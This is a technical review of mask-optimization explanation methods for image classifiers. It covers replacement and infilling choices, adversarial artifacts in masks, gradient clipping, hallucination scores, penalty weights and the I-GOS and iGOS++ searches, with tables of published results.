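CA-GAN, the strongest infiller, gave by far the best crop score and the worst localization. Chang and colleagues expected something like this, since a compact mask on a bird's head won't match a box around the whole bird. A box placed in the centre of every image, with no explanation method, has a crop score of 0.414 and scores 46.9% on localization, so CA-GAN is the only replacement that clearly beats it on the crop score.

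FIDO's sampled masks also contributed to the improvement. In a smaller test on 1,000 images, ordinary meaningful perturbation with blur had a crop score of 1.097. FIDO's masks scored 0.763 with blur and −0.092 with CA-GAN. When Chang and colleagues rounded ordinary masks to on or off so that they could use them with CA-GAN, the score ranged from 0.535 to 1.426, depending on the cut-off.

### Deletion or preservation with an infiller

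Chang and colleagues preferred the preservation objective because deletion masks showed more artifacts, which they suspected was because a class is easier to suppress than to maintain. Agarwal and Nguyen used the same infiller but preferred deletion. Preservation keeps only a small piece of the object, so the infiller has to generate the whole background, which it was not trained to do. In their bird photographs, it added feathers and beaks to the background. Deletion only requires the infiller to replace the object with more of the surrounding background, which is close to its training task. After deletion with the infiller, 8.9% of the 1,000 birds were still recognizable, fewer than with blur or grey but more than with noise.

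They tested the idea with a simplified deletion search that starts with the intact image, removes two mask cells at a time, and stops when the class probability reaches chance. The table compares this search with ordinary meaningful perturbation and with FIDO. The deletion score is the average class probability as pixels turn grey in order of claimed importance, so lower is better.

| Method | Localization error | Deletion score |
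|---|---|---|
| Meaningful perturbation, blur | 29.35% | 0.165 |
| Simplified search, blur | 24.40% | 0.153 |
| Simplified search, infilling | 24.03% | 0.131 |
| FIDO, infilling | 27.90% | 0.164 |

Nearly all of the gain in localization came from simplifying the search. The infiller made more difference to the deletion score. That test replaces pixels with grey, so it didn't favor masks made with the infiller. The results support using the deletion objective with this infiller, though FIDO differs from the simplified search in more than its objective.

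### When the infiller puts the object back

An infiller can also restore the removed object if traces of it remain. Lindl and colleagues replaced LIME's flat colours with infills from LaMa, a more recent network. In one photograph, they removed a segment containing three rose hips, but a few red pixels remained around the edge of the hole. LaMa rebuilt the rose hips from these pixels, and the classifier's confidence stayed high. When they widened the hole by 8 pixels on every side, LaMa filled it with background and the confidence fell sharply.

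LaMa's first output was reasonable by the rules of probability. Suppose the visible part of a picture shows a nest, and three quarters of the plausible completions include a bird. If the network gives "bird" a score of 0.9 when there is one and 0.1 when there isn't, the average score is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. Hiding the bird therefore lowers the score only from 0.9 to 0.7, even if the network relied only on the bird. The result correctly describes what one can infer from the nest, but it is a poor guide to which pixels the network used.

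Infillers also pick up biases from their training photographs, and these affect the explanation without any visible sign. Infilling does not guarantee realism either. Lindl and colleagues compared edited and real photographs using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in a classifier's internal features. LaMa's images scored 6.7, but those from DeepFill, the older infiller that Agarwal and Nguyen had used, scored 56.5, worse than LIME's flat colours at 30.5.

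Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, produce more convincing fills but need much more computation. Because LIME needs about 1,000 edited images per explanation, Lindl and colleagues ruled out diffusion. According to them, *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) uses the diffusion model Stable Diffusion to remove or replace objects and backgrounds in drone images, but the computation required limits its use on a large scale.

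Cohen and colleagues limit computation by using Stable Diffusion only to test finished explanations, with about ten edits per image. They use it to repaint the highlighted region as the network's second-choice class, then check whether the prediction switches. Stable Diffusion handled scattered single pixels badly and could not draw some of ImageNet's finer categories. When more than half of the image was masked, it often just added a new object of the second class, which could change the prediction regardless of what the mask had removed.

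### The same masks on blur and on grey

The SEAMS masks from the previous section provide a direct test of how much a preservation mask depends on its surroundings. Trędowicz and colleagues optimized them on composites that always contained a heavily blurred copy of the photograph. They then placed the finished masks on two backgrounds, blur and plain grey, and recorded ViT-S/16's class probability for each.

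| | Blurred surroundings | Grey surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten images | 0.934 | 0.682 |
| Spaniel | 0.932 | 0.341 |
| Coucal (a bird) | 1.000 | 0.261 |
| Carousel | 0.968 | 0.967 |

The kept pixels are identical in both columns. They are enough for the network to identify the carousel in either column, but the spaniel and the coucal only when a blurred version of the rest of the photograph surrounds them. These masks keep less than 2% of the image on average, so the replacement makes up nearly all of the network's input.

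Trędowicz and colleagues attribute the gap to the masks' reliance on coarse context in the blur. That probably explains much of it, but a fragment of a spaniel on a grey background is also an unfamiliar image, and the test can't separate the two causes. Running the network on the blurred photograph with no mask would help by showing how much of the 0.932 comes from the blur alone. Trędowicz and colleagues also call the grey scores conservative lower bounds, but a third replacement could score even lower.

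A claim of sufficiency should therefore name the replacement, as in "these pixels are enough for 'spaniel' on a blurred copy of the photograph." Without the replacement, the claim leaves out part of the experiment, and others can't check it.

### Choosing a replacement

The easiest precaution is to run the network on the replacement image alone before starting a search. If the target score is already high, a preservation search can succeed with an almost empty mask, and a deletion search may never succeed. The replacement should also differ visibly from the object in colour and texture, as the black cat and white plate examples show.

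The choice also depends on the objective. A deletion mask usually removes a small region, so an infiller is suitable if the hole extends a few pixels past the object and someone checks the infilled images. In medical images, the natural replacement for a lesion is healthy tissue, and *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* cites studies that generate it. A preservation mask replaces most of the image, which makes infillers more likely to copy parts of the object into the background. Grey or blur is easier to interpret in that case, and reporting the score for both is useful. For a vision transformer, users can also round a finished mask to whole patches and drop the tokens for the removed patches.

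Testing a finished mask with a second replacement is a stricter test for preservation than for deletion, because unfamiliar images tend to lower the score, which is what a deletion mask is meant to do. Fong and Vedaldi learned deletion masks with blur, simplified them to on/off regions, and applied them to 5,000 images with blur, noise and a constant colour. The score dropped quickly with all three, and they took this as a sign that the masks had found the right regions. But noise or a flat colour might have lowered the score almost anywhere in the image. Removing random regions of the same size and shape shows how much of the drop comes from the replacement.

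## How mask optimization finds adversarial patterns

Even with a well-chosen replacement, a mask search can meet its objective without marking any evidence, because it solves almost the same problem as an adversarial attack. An attack follows the gradient ∂*f*/∂*z*ᵢ, the sensitivity of the score to pixel *i*. By the chain-rule formula from the first section, a mask search follows this gradient multiplied by *x*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ, the difference between the original pixel and its replacement.

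The extra factor restricts the search a little, because a mask can only move a pixel towards its replacement, whereas an attack can make it lighter or darker. But the mask can move it much further. Goodfellow and colleagues changed each value by only 1/255 of the brightness range, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. If a pixel differs from its replacement by half the range, a mask value of 0.9 already moves it by about 13 of those steps.

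A full-resolution mask also has tens of thousands of adjustable values, or three times as many if each colour channel has separate values. Limiting the mask's area doesn't remove the danger, since 5% of a 224 by 224 pixel image is still about 2,500 pixels. Trędowicz and colleagues confined an ordinary adversarial attack to the 5% of pixels that SEAMS ranked highest in each of 100 images. With changes of at most 8/255 per value, the attack succeeded on 85% of the images for one vision transformer and 57% for another.

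### A linear example

Suppose a linear classifier scores an image of 10,000 pixels, and the mask replaces removed pixels with black. Each pixel contributes +0.01 or −0.01 to the score at random, so about 5,000 contributions are negative and the total is close to zero.

A preservation search looks for a higher score. It can set the mask to 0.9 at every negative pixel, which dims those pixels by 10% and shrinks each contribution from −0.01 to −0.009. This raises the score by 0.001 per pixel, or by 5 across 5,000 pixels. If the score is the log-odds of the class, a rise of 5 takes the probability from 50% to 99.3%. The mask has not removed any region, and a viewer would see only a faint grain.

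The effect depends on choosing the right pixels. Dimming 5,000 randomly chosen pixels by the same 10% would typically change the score by only about 0.07. The gradient gives the sign of each pixel's effect on the score, so the search can select the right pixels without trial and error.

Now suppose the mask must be constant on patches of 100 pixels. Each patch contains roughly as many positive pixels as negative ones, so most of their contributions cancel. About 50 of the 100 patches have a negative total, averaging −0.08. Dimming these patches by 10% gains 50 × 0.08 × 0.1 = 0.4, less than a tenth of the earlier gain.

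The usual defences against adversarial patterns make neighbouring mask values agree, for example with a total variation penalty or a low-resolution mask. They do this because the restriction would still let the mask select real evidence. If an object fills a patch and each of the patch's 100 pixels contributes +0.01, the patch contributes 1 in total, and a coarse mask can keep or remove it as easily as a fine one.

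An area penalty alone does not make a deletion search favor a mask that marks an object over one that marks scattered pixels. Dimming 5,000 scattered positive pixels by 10% lowers the score by 5 and adds an area penalty of 5,000 × 0.1 = 500. Completely removing an object made up of 500 positive pixels also lowers the score by 5 and adds a penalty of 500, so the two masks have the same objective value.

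Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the same weakness in a real linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. Changing every pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, in the direction given by the sign of its weight, raised the error rate to 99%. The pattern of signs had no recognizable connection to the difference between a 3 and a 7, so showing it as an explanation would tell a person very little.

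The same explanation applies to deep networks, even though they are not linear. *Extremal Contours* (Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) attributes adversarial masks to the unconstrained degrees of freedom in a dense mask. It avoids the problem by describing the region with a smooth outline that has only a few parameters.

### Swirls on a cup and marks in the sky

In 2017, Fong and Vedaldi published two examples of failed deletion masks, both from searches that lowered GoogLeNet's scores for its five most likely classes at once. For a photograph of a cup, they applied a constant colour, noise and blur jointly, and the mask formed highly structured swirls along the rim. For a photograph containing a pole, they used only a constant colour, and the mask left the pole in place but put sharp, unnatural marks in the sky. Both masks made GoogLeNet misclassify the image.

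The marks in the sky are easy to recognize as a mistake. The swirls are harder to spot because they lie on the object, and someone who saw only a blurred heatmap might conclude that GoogLeNet identifies cups by their rims. The cup example also shows that combining several replacements does not reliably prevent these patterns.

The standard penalties weren't enough to prevent adversarial patterns either. The settings listed for the sky example include the same area and smoothness weights that Fong and Vedaldi used by default in their finished method. Their other precautions, such as shifting the mask by small random amounts and using blur, must therefore have helped prevent these patterns. Two pictures are too few to show how often such failures happen.

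### Why a low score does not expose an artifact

An artifact can lower the score just as removing real evidence does. Qi, Khorram and Li (2019) measured this in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, the paper that introduced I-GOS, by turning off the method's defences against artifacts one at a time. They compared the deletion score with an insertion score, which is the average class probability as pixels are restored to a heavily blurred copy of the image in order of their assigned importance.

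| Masks for VGG19 | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224, all defences | 0.034 | 0.525 |
| 224 × 224, no smoothness penalty | 0.031 | 0.371 |
| 224 × 224, no added noise | 0.056 | 0.419 |
| 28 × 28, all defences | 0.090 | 0.570 |
| 28 × 28, no smoothness penalty | 0.084 | 0.518 |

Without the smoothness penalty, the deletion score of the full-resolution masks improved slightly, but the insertion score fell by almost a third. Qi and colleagues explain that an adversarial mask can suppress a class through irrelevant pixels, and that the network can't recognize anything when only those pixels are revealed. The insertion score fell much less for the coarse masks, as expected from the patch example.

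Some of the drop may occur because scattered pixels on a blurred background make an unfamiliar image, so even a mask that marked real evidence in small pieces could have a low insertion score. One picture, of a daddy longlegs, falls between the two cases. The mask covered all of the animal's legs when noise was added during the search, but it covered less without noise, perhaps because breaking each leg was enough to reduce the network's confidence. Such a mask is on the right object but leaves out most of the evidence.

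Qi and colleagues found that methods like theirs usually work badly when the network's confidence is below 1% or its prediction is wrong. This limits the methods' usefulness, since a wrong prediction is often the one a user most wants to explain.

### Explaining a class that is not in the picture

Wagner and colleagues devised a more direct test by asking for an explanation of a class that isn't in the image. A search that doesn't exploit adversarial patterns should fail, because the image contains no evidence of that class for the mask to reveal.

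One experiment used 1,000 ImageNet photographs for which the network gave the correct class a probability of at least 0.995. The target for each photograph was the class with the lowest probability. The search started with an empty mask, which produced a plain grey image, and added parts of the photograph to raise the target's probability. The penalty on mask area was dropped to make adversarial patterns as easy as possible to find. Each colour channel had its own mask values.

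| Network | Absent class produced, no defence | With gradient clipping |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 100% | 0.2% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 100% | 0.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 100% | 0.0% |

In one example, the photograph showed an agama, a kind of lizard, and the target was "limousine". The undefended search produced an image that VGG16 classified as a limousine with probability 1. The mask values were so small that Wagner and colleagues had to amplify them sevenfold to make the pattern visible in print. With their defence, the result was almost plain grey.

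They then repeated the test with a completely black image and 998 target classes. The undefended search succeeded for every class on all four networks, even though a mask with a grey replacement can only set the shade of each pixel in each channel. The defended search succeeded for at most 0.1% of the classes.

These figures show what an unconstrained search can do, but not how often a search for the predicted class ends in an artifact. That search has real evidence available, and most methods penalize area. But the agama picture suggests that the correct class is affected too. When the target was "agama", the undefended mask was much sparser than the defended one. Wagner and colleagues suspect that the search had added structures that weren't in the image, so the mask could keep less of the lizard.

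The near-zero rates with the defence also need a second check, because a defence that stopped the search from working would give near-zero rates too. The same agama example provides this check, where the defended search still produced a recognizable lizard when the target was "agama".

### Gradient clipping

The defence treats each neuron as a detector for one feature at one position in the image. If the edited image activates a detector more strongly than the original did, the edit has introduced a new feature. Wagner and colleagues therefore want every neuron's output on the edited image to lie between zero and its output on the original.

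Let *h*ᵢ(*x*) be the output of neuron *i* on the original image and *h*ᵢ(*z*) its output on the composite. The limits are

*L*ᵢ = min(0, *h*ᵢ(*x*)) and *U*ᵢ = max(0, *h*ᵢ(*x*))

and the requirement is *L*ᵢ ≤ *h*ᵢ(*z*) ≤ *U*ᵢ. For a rectifier, whose output is never negative, the lower limit is always 0 and only the upper one matters.

One way to impose this would be to penalize violations, but someone would then have to tune the weight of the penalty. Another would be to insert an extra layer after each nonlinearity that replaces the neuron's output with

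min(*U*ᵢ, max(*L*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ(*z*)))

This expression leaves the output alone inside the limits and cuts it off at the nearer limit outside them. Wagner and colleagues rejected the extra layer because the search would then be explaining a modified network. They kept only its effect on the gradient. The expression has a slope of 1 inside the limits and 0 outside, so the chain rule gives

gradient passed back = gradient received × (1 if *L*ᵢ ≤ *h*ᵢ(*z*) ≤ *U*ᵢ, otherwise 0)

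They apply this rule after every nonlinearity except the final classification layer, and run the network forwards as usual.

For example, suppose a rectifier outputs 2.0 on the original photograph. If it outputs 1.5 on the composite, the gradient passes through and the search can restore more of the feature. If the output reaches 2.3, the rule blocks the gradient that would strengthen the feature further. A limousine detector that output 0 on the lizard photograph has an upper limit of 0, so the rule blocks its gradient as soon as it becomes active.

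The rule makes new features less likely but doesn't fully prevent them. It doesn't cap activations in the forward pass, so a neuron can still exceed its limit as a side effect of changes made through other neurons. Once that happens, the rule also blocks any gradient that would bring the neuron back down.

Clipping needs no tuning and does not limit the mask's resolution or smoothness, so the masks can show fine detail. *HyenaPixel* (2024), which presents a design for image classifiers, uses the method to visualize what these classifiers respond to, but adds noise to the input as regularization in addition to clipping.

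### Does an altered gradient still explain the network?

Altered gradients can be misleading. Guided backpropagation and DeconvNet, two older methods, change how the gradient passes through rectifiers and display the result as a heatmap. Qi and colleagues cite a proof by Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) that both methods essentially recover part of the input image. Their heatmaps have crisp object boundaries that don't necessarily reflect anything the network has learned. Masks made with gradient clipping also consist mostly of object edges, so they may have the same problem.

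However, a mask search with clipping uses the altered gradient only to find an image, whereas guided backpropagation presents the gradient itself as the explanation. Anyone can run the resulting image through the unmodified network, and the probability the network gives it, say 0.99, does not depend on how the search found the image.

As with any preservation mask, though, this check doesn't show that the kept region is the smallest that would work. The undefended agama mask was sparser, so it scored better on the plain preservation objective. Clipping changes the problem to finding a small region that preserves the prediction without activating new features. When many masks do this, the clipping rule helps determine which one the user sees.

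Clipping may also discard legitimate evidence. A neuron that responds to plain backgrounds might become more active when the mask removes nearby texture. If the network relies on the absence of texture, that increase is informative, but clipping treats it as a false feature introduced by the mask.

To support their masks, Wagner and colleagues report a deletion score of 0.064 on ResNet-50, against 0.108 for the best of the methods they compared. As the I-GOS results show, deletion scores can't distinguish fine-grained evidence from fine-grained artifacts, so the wrong-class test is stronger support. Another useful check is to randomize the network's weights and repeat the search. If the masks hardly change, they come from the image and the search procedure rather than from what the network learned. Trędowicz and colleagues did this for SEAMS, which uses ordinary gradients, and found a correlation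 of only 0.28 between the masks before and after randomization.

SEAMS also has a full-resolution mask, but it defends against adversarial patterns mainly through random variation. At every step, the search crops, rotates and recolours the composite at random and changes the material around the kept pixels. A pattern that works only at exact pixel positions is unlikely to keep working after these changes, whereas a lizard's head usually will.

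### Counting the edges a mask adds

Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, turned the idea of an invented feature into a number. Their hallucination score counts the edges that are present in the masked image but not in the original:

hallucination score = (number of edge pixels in the masked image that are not edge pixels in the original) / (number of edge pixels in the original)

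If the original has 4,000 edge pixels and the masked image has 600 edge pixels that the original lacks, the score is 0.15. A score of 0 means the mask added no edges.

In one example, the classifier correctly labeled a photograph of a barn. A pixel mask without smoothness constraints produced the outline of a second, artificial barn. A viewer would probably find the outline convincing because it looks like the right object, but its edges were not in the photograph.

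Kolek and colleagues compared unsmoothed pixel masks with the smooth masks of Fong and colleagues on 500 ImageNet photographs, using the classifier ResNet-18. The unsmoothed masks had extremely high hallucination scores, while the smooth masks scored very close to zero. They plot the individual and average scores on a logarithmic scale but don't give the numbers. The pattern was the same on a second classifier and for smooth masks covering 5%, 10% or 20% of the image. The two methods also control mask area differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing, but the gap is too large for this to matter much.

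Kolek and colleagues also divided the share of the class probability that each mask preserved by the share of the image's information that it kept. When they measured information by entropy, the unsmoothed masks scored highest of all the methods, even though they had the most invented edges. The researchers disqualified these masks because of their hallucination scores.

The score can be too high or too low. An accurate mask that cuts sharply across a lawn creates an edge along the cut, which counts as a hallucination even if it has no effect on the network. An edge detector might also miss a pattern as faint as the one in the limousine example. A very smooth mask can hardly create sharp edges, so it is almost guaranteed a low score whether or not it marks the right region. The score is more informative for methods that allow fine detail, including Kolek and colleagues' own, which masks edge-like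 components of the image instead of pixels.

### When an artifact counts as an error

One could object that artifacts are accurate findings. GoogLeNet does stop recognizing the pole when those marks appear in the sky, and in the linear example every pixel that the mask dims does count against the class. Fong and Vedaldi partly agree. They write that artifacts are informative because they explain part of the network's behaviour, but that they aim to describe the network under "normal operating conditions".

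Whether an artifact is an error therefore depends on the question. The marks in the sky are a good answer if a user wants to know how small an edit can change the label, and covering the whole pole would be a poor one. But the marks can't explain which part of the photograph led to the label, because they were not in the photograph when the network labeled it.

Fong and Vedaldi define an explanation as a rule that predicts the network's output on a specified range of inputs, and they measure its quality by how often the prediction is wrong. Someone who reads the sky mask as "GoogLeNet recognizes this pole by the sky" would expect the label to change if a cloud or a bird covered the same area, but it probably wouldn't. The mask accurately describes the network's response to one edited image that would almost never occur in normal use, but it is misleading about the ordinary images the user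 had in mind.

A mask should mark an adversarial pattern if the pattern was already in the input. Fong and Vedaldi learned deletion masks for 5,000 images that they had altered with an adversarial attack. Applying the masks suppressed the false label and, in 41% of cases, restored the network's original top label. The planted pattern caused the false prediction, so a useful mask had to disrupt it.

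The hardest cases are those in which a network relies on fine, scattered detail in ordinary images. A defence that requires smooth regions would hide this evidence along with the artifacts, even though the mask is meant to show what the network used. In photographs of the retina, for example, some signs of diabetic eye disease are red dots only a few pixels wide. Wagner and colleagues' fine-grained masks detected these dots in 86% of the images that contained them, compared with 50% for an earlier method based on coarse heatmaps. Networks can also classify images confidently from unaltered pixels that look meaningless to people, a problem known as overinterpretation.

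## Optimizing a mask with area and smoothness penalties

Meaningful perturbation makes adversarial patterns less likely by penalizing ragged masks, learning the mask at low resolution and shifting the photograph slightly at every step. Fong and Vedaldi minimize

λ₁·Σ(1 − *m*ᵢ) + λ₂·Σ(|Δₓ*m*ᵢ|^β + |Δᵧ*m*ᵢ|^β) + average of *f*(*z*(*m*))

The first term is the area penalty from the deletion objective, also called an L1 penalty because it sums absolute values. The second is total variation, where Δₓ*m*ᵢ is the difference between a mask cell and its neighbour to the right, and Δᵧ*m*ᵢ is the difference between that cell and the one below. The last term averages the target score over small random shifts of the photograph, called jitter. The published weights are λ₁ = 0.0001 and λ₂ = 0.01, with β = 3.

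The search starts from the central circle of blur described earlier and repeats these steps 300 times:

1. Enlarge the 28 by 28 mask eightfold, to the size of the photograph, and smooth it with a Gaussian blur of width 5 pixels.
2. Shift the photograph by 0 to 3 pixels, chosen at random.
3. Blur the photograph according to the mask, and run GoogLeNet on it to get the probability of the target class.
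4. Compute the gradient of the loss for each of the 784 mask values, and update the values.

The updates use Adam, a form of gradient descent that divides each value's step by the recent size of its gradients. While a value's gradient keeps the same sign, the value moves by roughly the learning rate per step. Fong and Vedaldi set the learning rate to 0.1, so a cell can go from fully kept to fully removed in about ten steps.

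### What each part does

Suppose one mask removes a block of 4 by 4 cells, and another removes 16 single cells scattered across the image. Both have an area penalty of 16 × 0.0001 = 0.0016. The block's outline separates 16 pairs of neighbouring cells, each with a difference of 1, so its smoothness penalty is 16 × 0.01 = 0.16. Each scattered cell differs from all four of its neighbours, which makes 64 pairs and a penalty of 0.64. To be worthwhile, the scattered mask must lower the class probability by more than about 0.64, and the block by more than about 0.16.

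The exponent of 3 favours soft edges. A drop from 1 to 0 between two neighbouring cells adds 1 to the total variation, but spreading the drop over four steps of 0.25 adds only 4 × 0.25³ = 0.0625. If the solid block fades out through three surrounding rings of cells, with mask values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, its area penalty rises to 0.0054 but its smoothness penalty falls to 0.0175, so the total is 0.023 instead of 0.162. This is partly why the method's masks look like soft blobs, and why a user who wants a definite region has to choose a cut-off.

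Enlarging and smoothing the mask further discourages scattered patterns. After step 1, a single removed cell reaches only about 30% removal at its centre, while the middle of the 4 by 4 block is more than 99% removed. Jitter moves the photograph under the mask from one step to the next, which discourages patterns that depend on exact pixel positions.

Qi and colleagues ran meaningful perturbation on VGG19 at several mask resolutions. The insertion score improved from 0.416 with a 224 by 224 mask to 0.534 at 28 by 28 and 0.565 at 14 by 14, while the deletion score got worse, rising from 0.048 to 0.106 and 0.175. This would be expected if coarse masks have fewer adversarial patterns available, but Qi and colleagues point out that the insertion test also favours coarse masks because it reveals the image in larger pieces with more context.

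### The 2017 experiments

Fong and Vedaldi first tested whether their masks found small regions. They thresholded each method's heatmap at several values, drew the tightest box around what remained, and blurred the image inside the box. They then looked for the smallest box that moved GoogLeNet's probability 80%, 90%, 95% or 99% of the way from its value on the original photograph to its value on a fully blurred one. Meaningful perturbation gave the smallest boxes on average for all four targets, but it had an advantage because its masks were the only heatmaps optimized for this blur.

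In the test on 5,000 images with blur, noise and a constant colour, the learned masks were blurred again and thresholded at 20 levels from 0 to 0.95. Thresholds from 0.2 to 0.6 tended to produce masks that covered the part the original mask had marked. The quick drop in score therefore didn't depend on the fine detail of the learned masks, though the noise and constant colour may have contributed to it.

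In a photograph of a truck, another heatmap method had highlighted the back bumper, but blurring a box over the bumper by hand raised the "truck" probability from 0.717 to 0.850. Blurring a box based on the learned mask suppressed that probability. To explain the spoon in the "chocolate sauce" picture, Fong and Vedaldi suggest that ImageNet's photographs of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars, which seemed to be true of the ones they looked at.

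They also noticed that masks on animals seemed to highlight faces more than feet, and checked this on 3,558 photographs from 76 classes in which people had marked the eyes and feet. They averaged the mask over a 5 by 5 window around each mark. The eyes had lower values than the feet, meaning more removal, in all 76 classes. The difference varied widely, with the average value at the feet 3.82 times that at the eyes for tigers but only 1.07 times for bison. The starting circle may explain some of the difference between eyes and feet, since the search begins by removing the centre of the photograph and feet are often near the bottom.

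Another experiment used the masks to detect adversarial attacks. Masks for attacked images looked abnormal, so Fong and Vedaldi trained a second network, AlexNet, to tell them from masks for clean images. After training on 4,000 examples, it classified 93.6% of another 1,000 correctly, far better than it did with other kinds of heatmap. All the attacked images came from the same attack, so this accuracy may not hold for others. When they applied the masks to the attacked images, the original label always returned to the network's top five, and the correct label came first in 37% of cases.

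The weakest result came from the pointing game, which counts how often the strongest point of a heatmap lies on an object of the right class. On about 20,000 photographs of everyday scenes from COCO, meaningful perturbation scored 37.49%. Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from a late layer of the network, scored 41.10%, and always pointing at the centre scored 27.93%. On the harder photographs, with small objects and several classes, the two methods scored almost the same, at 30.64% and 30.59%.

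Fong and Vedaldi did not expect to do well here, because a deletion mask may mark a small part of an object or something beside it. But they also noticed that the method failed to mark very small objects at all, which they attributed to the two penalties. A simpler method, which slid a soft-edged circle of blur across the image without optimization or penalties, supports this explanation. It scored 45.41%, so the blur itself was not the problem.

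### How the weights change the mask

The example masks show why the weights matter. The table gives the total penalty for each of them and for a mask that blurs the whole image. If all four masks suppress the class equally well, the one with the lowest penalty has the lowest loss.

| Weights | Solid block | Scattered cells | Soft-edged block | Whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 0.162 | 0.642 | **0.023** | 0.078 |
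| Area weight ÷ 10 | 0.160 | 0.640 | 0.018 | **0.008** |
| Area weight × 100 | **0.320** | 0.800 | 0.558 | 7.840 |
| Smoothness weight ÷ 100 | **0.003** | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.078 |
| Smoothness weight × 10 | 1.602 | 6.402 | 0.180 | **0.078** |

If the area weight is too low or the smoothness weight is too high, blurring everything becomes the best solution, since a uniform mask has no variation to penalize. The search is local, though, so it may stop at a broad blob first. If the area weight is too high, even the block with the smallest penalty has to lower the probability by more than 0.32. If the network originally gave the class a probability of only 0.3, the best mask removes nothing. If the smoothness weight is too low, the penalty for the scattered cells is only 0.005 higher than for the solid block, so an adversarial pattern has a lower total loss if it suppresses the class even slightly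 better. The swirls on the cup appeared with both weights at a tenth of their published values.

One can spot these failures by looking at the mask and the final score together. Speckle, thin lines or repeating texture in the mask suggest that the smoothness penalty is too weak. An almost empty mask and an unchanged score suggest that the penalties are too strong for this object, which is likely if the object is small or the network had low confidence in it. When the mask covers most of the picture, the area weight may be too low, but if the score is still high, the replacement probably isn't removing the evidence.

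One set of weights will not suit every image, and weights don't always carry over between programs. The software library trw, which has its own version of meaningful perturbation, uses a default area weight of 0.1, a thousand times the 2017 value. If trw summed the penalty over all 784 cells, removing ten cells would add 1 to the penalty, more than any mask could offset by lowering a probability. It presumably averages over the cells instead, which would make its area weight per cell 0.00013, close to the original. Its smoothness weight of 0.2 would then be about a fortieth of the original.

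### Blur, stopping time and random starts

Settings other than the penalty weights can also change the explanation. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) varied the blur width, the number of steps and the random seed that determined the starting mask. They used 1,735 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers: GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, and versions of both trained to resist adversarial attacks.

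They replaced the central circle with random starting masks because they thought the circle biased the search towards photographs with an object in the middle. Five seeds gave noticeably different masks for the ordinary networks. The average structural similarity, a measure that equals 1 for identical images, was 0.74 for GoogLeNet and 0.72 for ResNet-50, compared with about 0.95 for the attack-resistant versions. This fits the idea that ordinary networks have many adversarial shortcuts, and that the search finds different ones from different starting masks.

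The result also depended on the number of steps. On a photograph of a studio couch, the mask for ResNet-50 looked stable at step 209, noisy at steps 289, 309 and 319, stable again at 379 and 409, and noisy at 449. The quality of a mask taken at step 300 would therefore have depended on chance. The learning rate of 0.1 may partly explain this instability, because it is large for values that only range from 0 to 1. The mask for the attack-resistant ResNet-50 settled after about ten steps.

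Across the whole collection, changing the number of steps made the average insertion score vary 74 times as much as changing the seed did, and changing the blur width made it vary 16.6 times as much. The first figure is probably inflated because one setting used only ten steps. The average also understates the effect of the seed, since individual masks changed with the seed but the changes largely cancelled out. A stable benchmark score therefore does not mean that the explanation of any one image is stable.

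Bansal and colleagues didn't vary λ₁ or λ₂, but their results suggest the simple precaution of running the search from several starting masks and comparing the results at more than one stopping point.

### Better descent directions with I-GOS

Some of this instability comes from the search itself. Qi and colleagues argue that gradient descent often gets stuck in a poor local optimum. In their two examples, meaningful perturbation marked a person in a photograph of a yawl (a sailing boat) and the grass in one of an impala. But a network might use people and grass as evidence, so these examples alone don't show that the search got stuck.

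Their method, I-GOS, keeps almost the same loss but changes the direction of each step. The search already knows one mask that suppresses the class, namely the mask of all zeros, which blurs the whole image. I-GOS therefore measures the gradient at 20 points on the straight line between the current mask and that one, and averages them:

(1/20)·Σ ∂*f*(*z*((*s*/20)·*m*))/∂*m*, for *s* = 1 to 20

I-GOS optimizes the mask with a version of integrated gradients, an earlier attribution method that averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. It uses the averaged gradient only for the target score, and adds the ordinary gradients of the area and smoothness penalties.

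This can help in the earlier toy model *f* = *a* + *b* − *ab*, where an ordinary deletion search can't get started from a full mask. Between the full and empty masks, both pieces are partly faded, so each affects the output. The average slope over the 20 points is about 0.17, so the search starts removing both.

Averaging 20 gradients makes each step slow. To take fewer steps, I-GOS uses a backtracking line search, which tries a large step first and shrinks it until the loss falls by enough. On ResNet-50 with a 28 by 28 mask, I-GOS took 5.7 seconds per image, compared with 14.7 for meaningful perturbation.

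Qi and colleagues also compared the two searches on VGG19 with the same weights:

| Area weight, smoothness weight | Final loss, meaningful perturbation | Final loss, I-GOS | Insertion, meaningful perturbation | Insertion, I-GOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.2 | 0.335 | 0.224 | 0.534 | 0.542 |
| 0.1, 2 | 0.486 | 0.374 | 0.531 | 0.562 |
| 1, 20 | 0.679 | 0.610 | 0.521 | 0.570 |

I-GOS reached a lower loss every time, which is good evidence that ordinary gradient descent was stopping too early. Raising both weights a hundredfold slightly worsened the insertion scores of masks from meaningful perturbation but improved those of masks from I-GOS, so weights tuned for one search method may be wrong for another.

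For the insertion score, the line search matters as much as the new direction. With a fixed step size, I-GOS scored 0.540 on insertion at the highest weights, barely above the best result for meaningful perturbation, although it kept most of its advantage on deletion. Qi and colleagues have no proof that the method converges, and they saw it stop at local optima in some cases.

### Deletion and insertion together in iGOS++

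*iGOS++* (Khorram, Lawson and Li, 2020) adds preservation, which its authors call insertion, to the deletion objective of I-GOS. Simply adding an insertion term to the loss did not work well, so they learn two masks, *m*₁ for deletion and *m*₂ for insertion, and minimize

*f*(*z*(*m*₁)) − *f*(*z*(1 − *m*₂)) + *f*(*z*(*m*₁*m*₂)) − *f*(*z*(1 − *m*₁*m*₂)) + penalties

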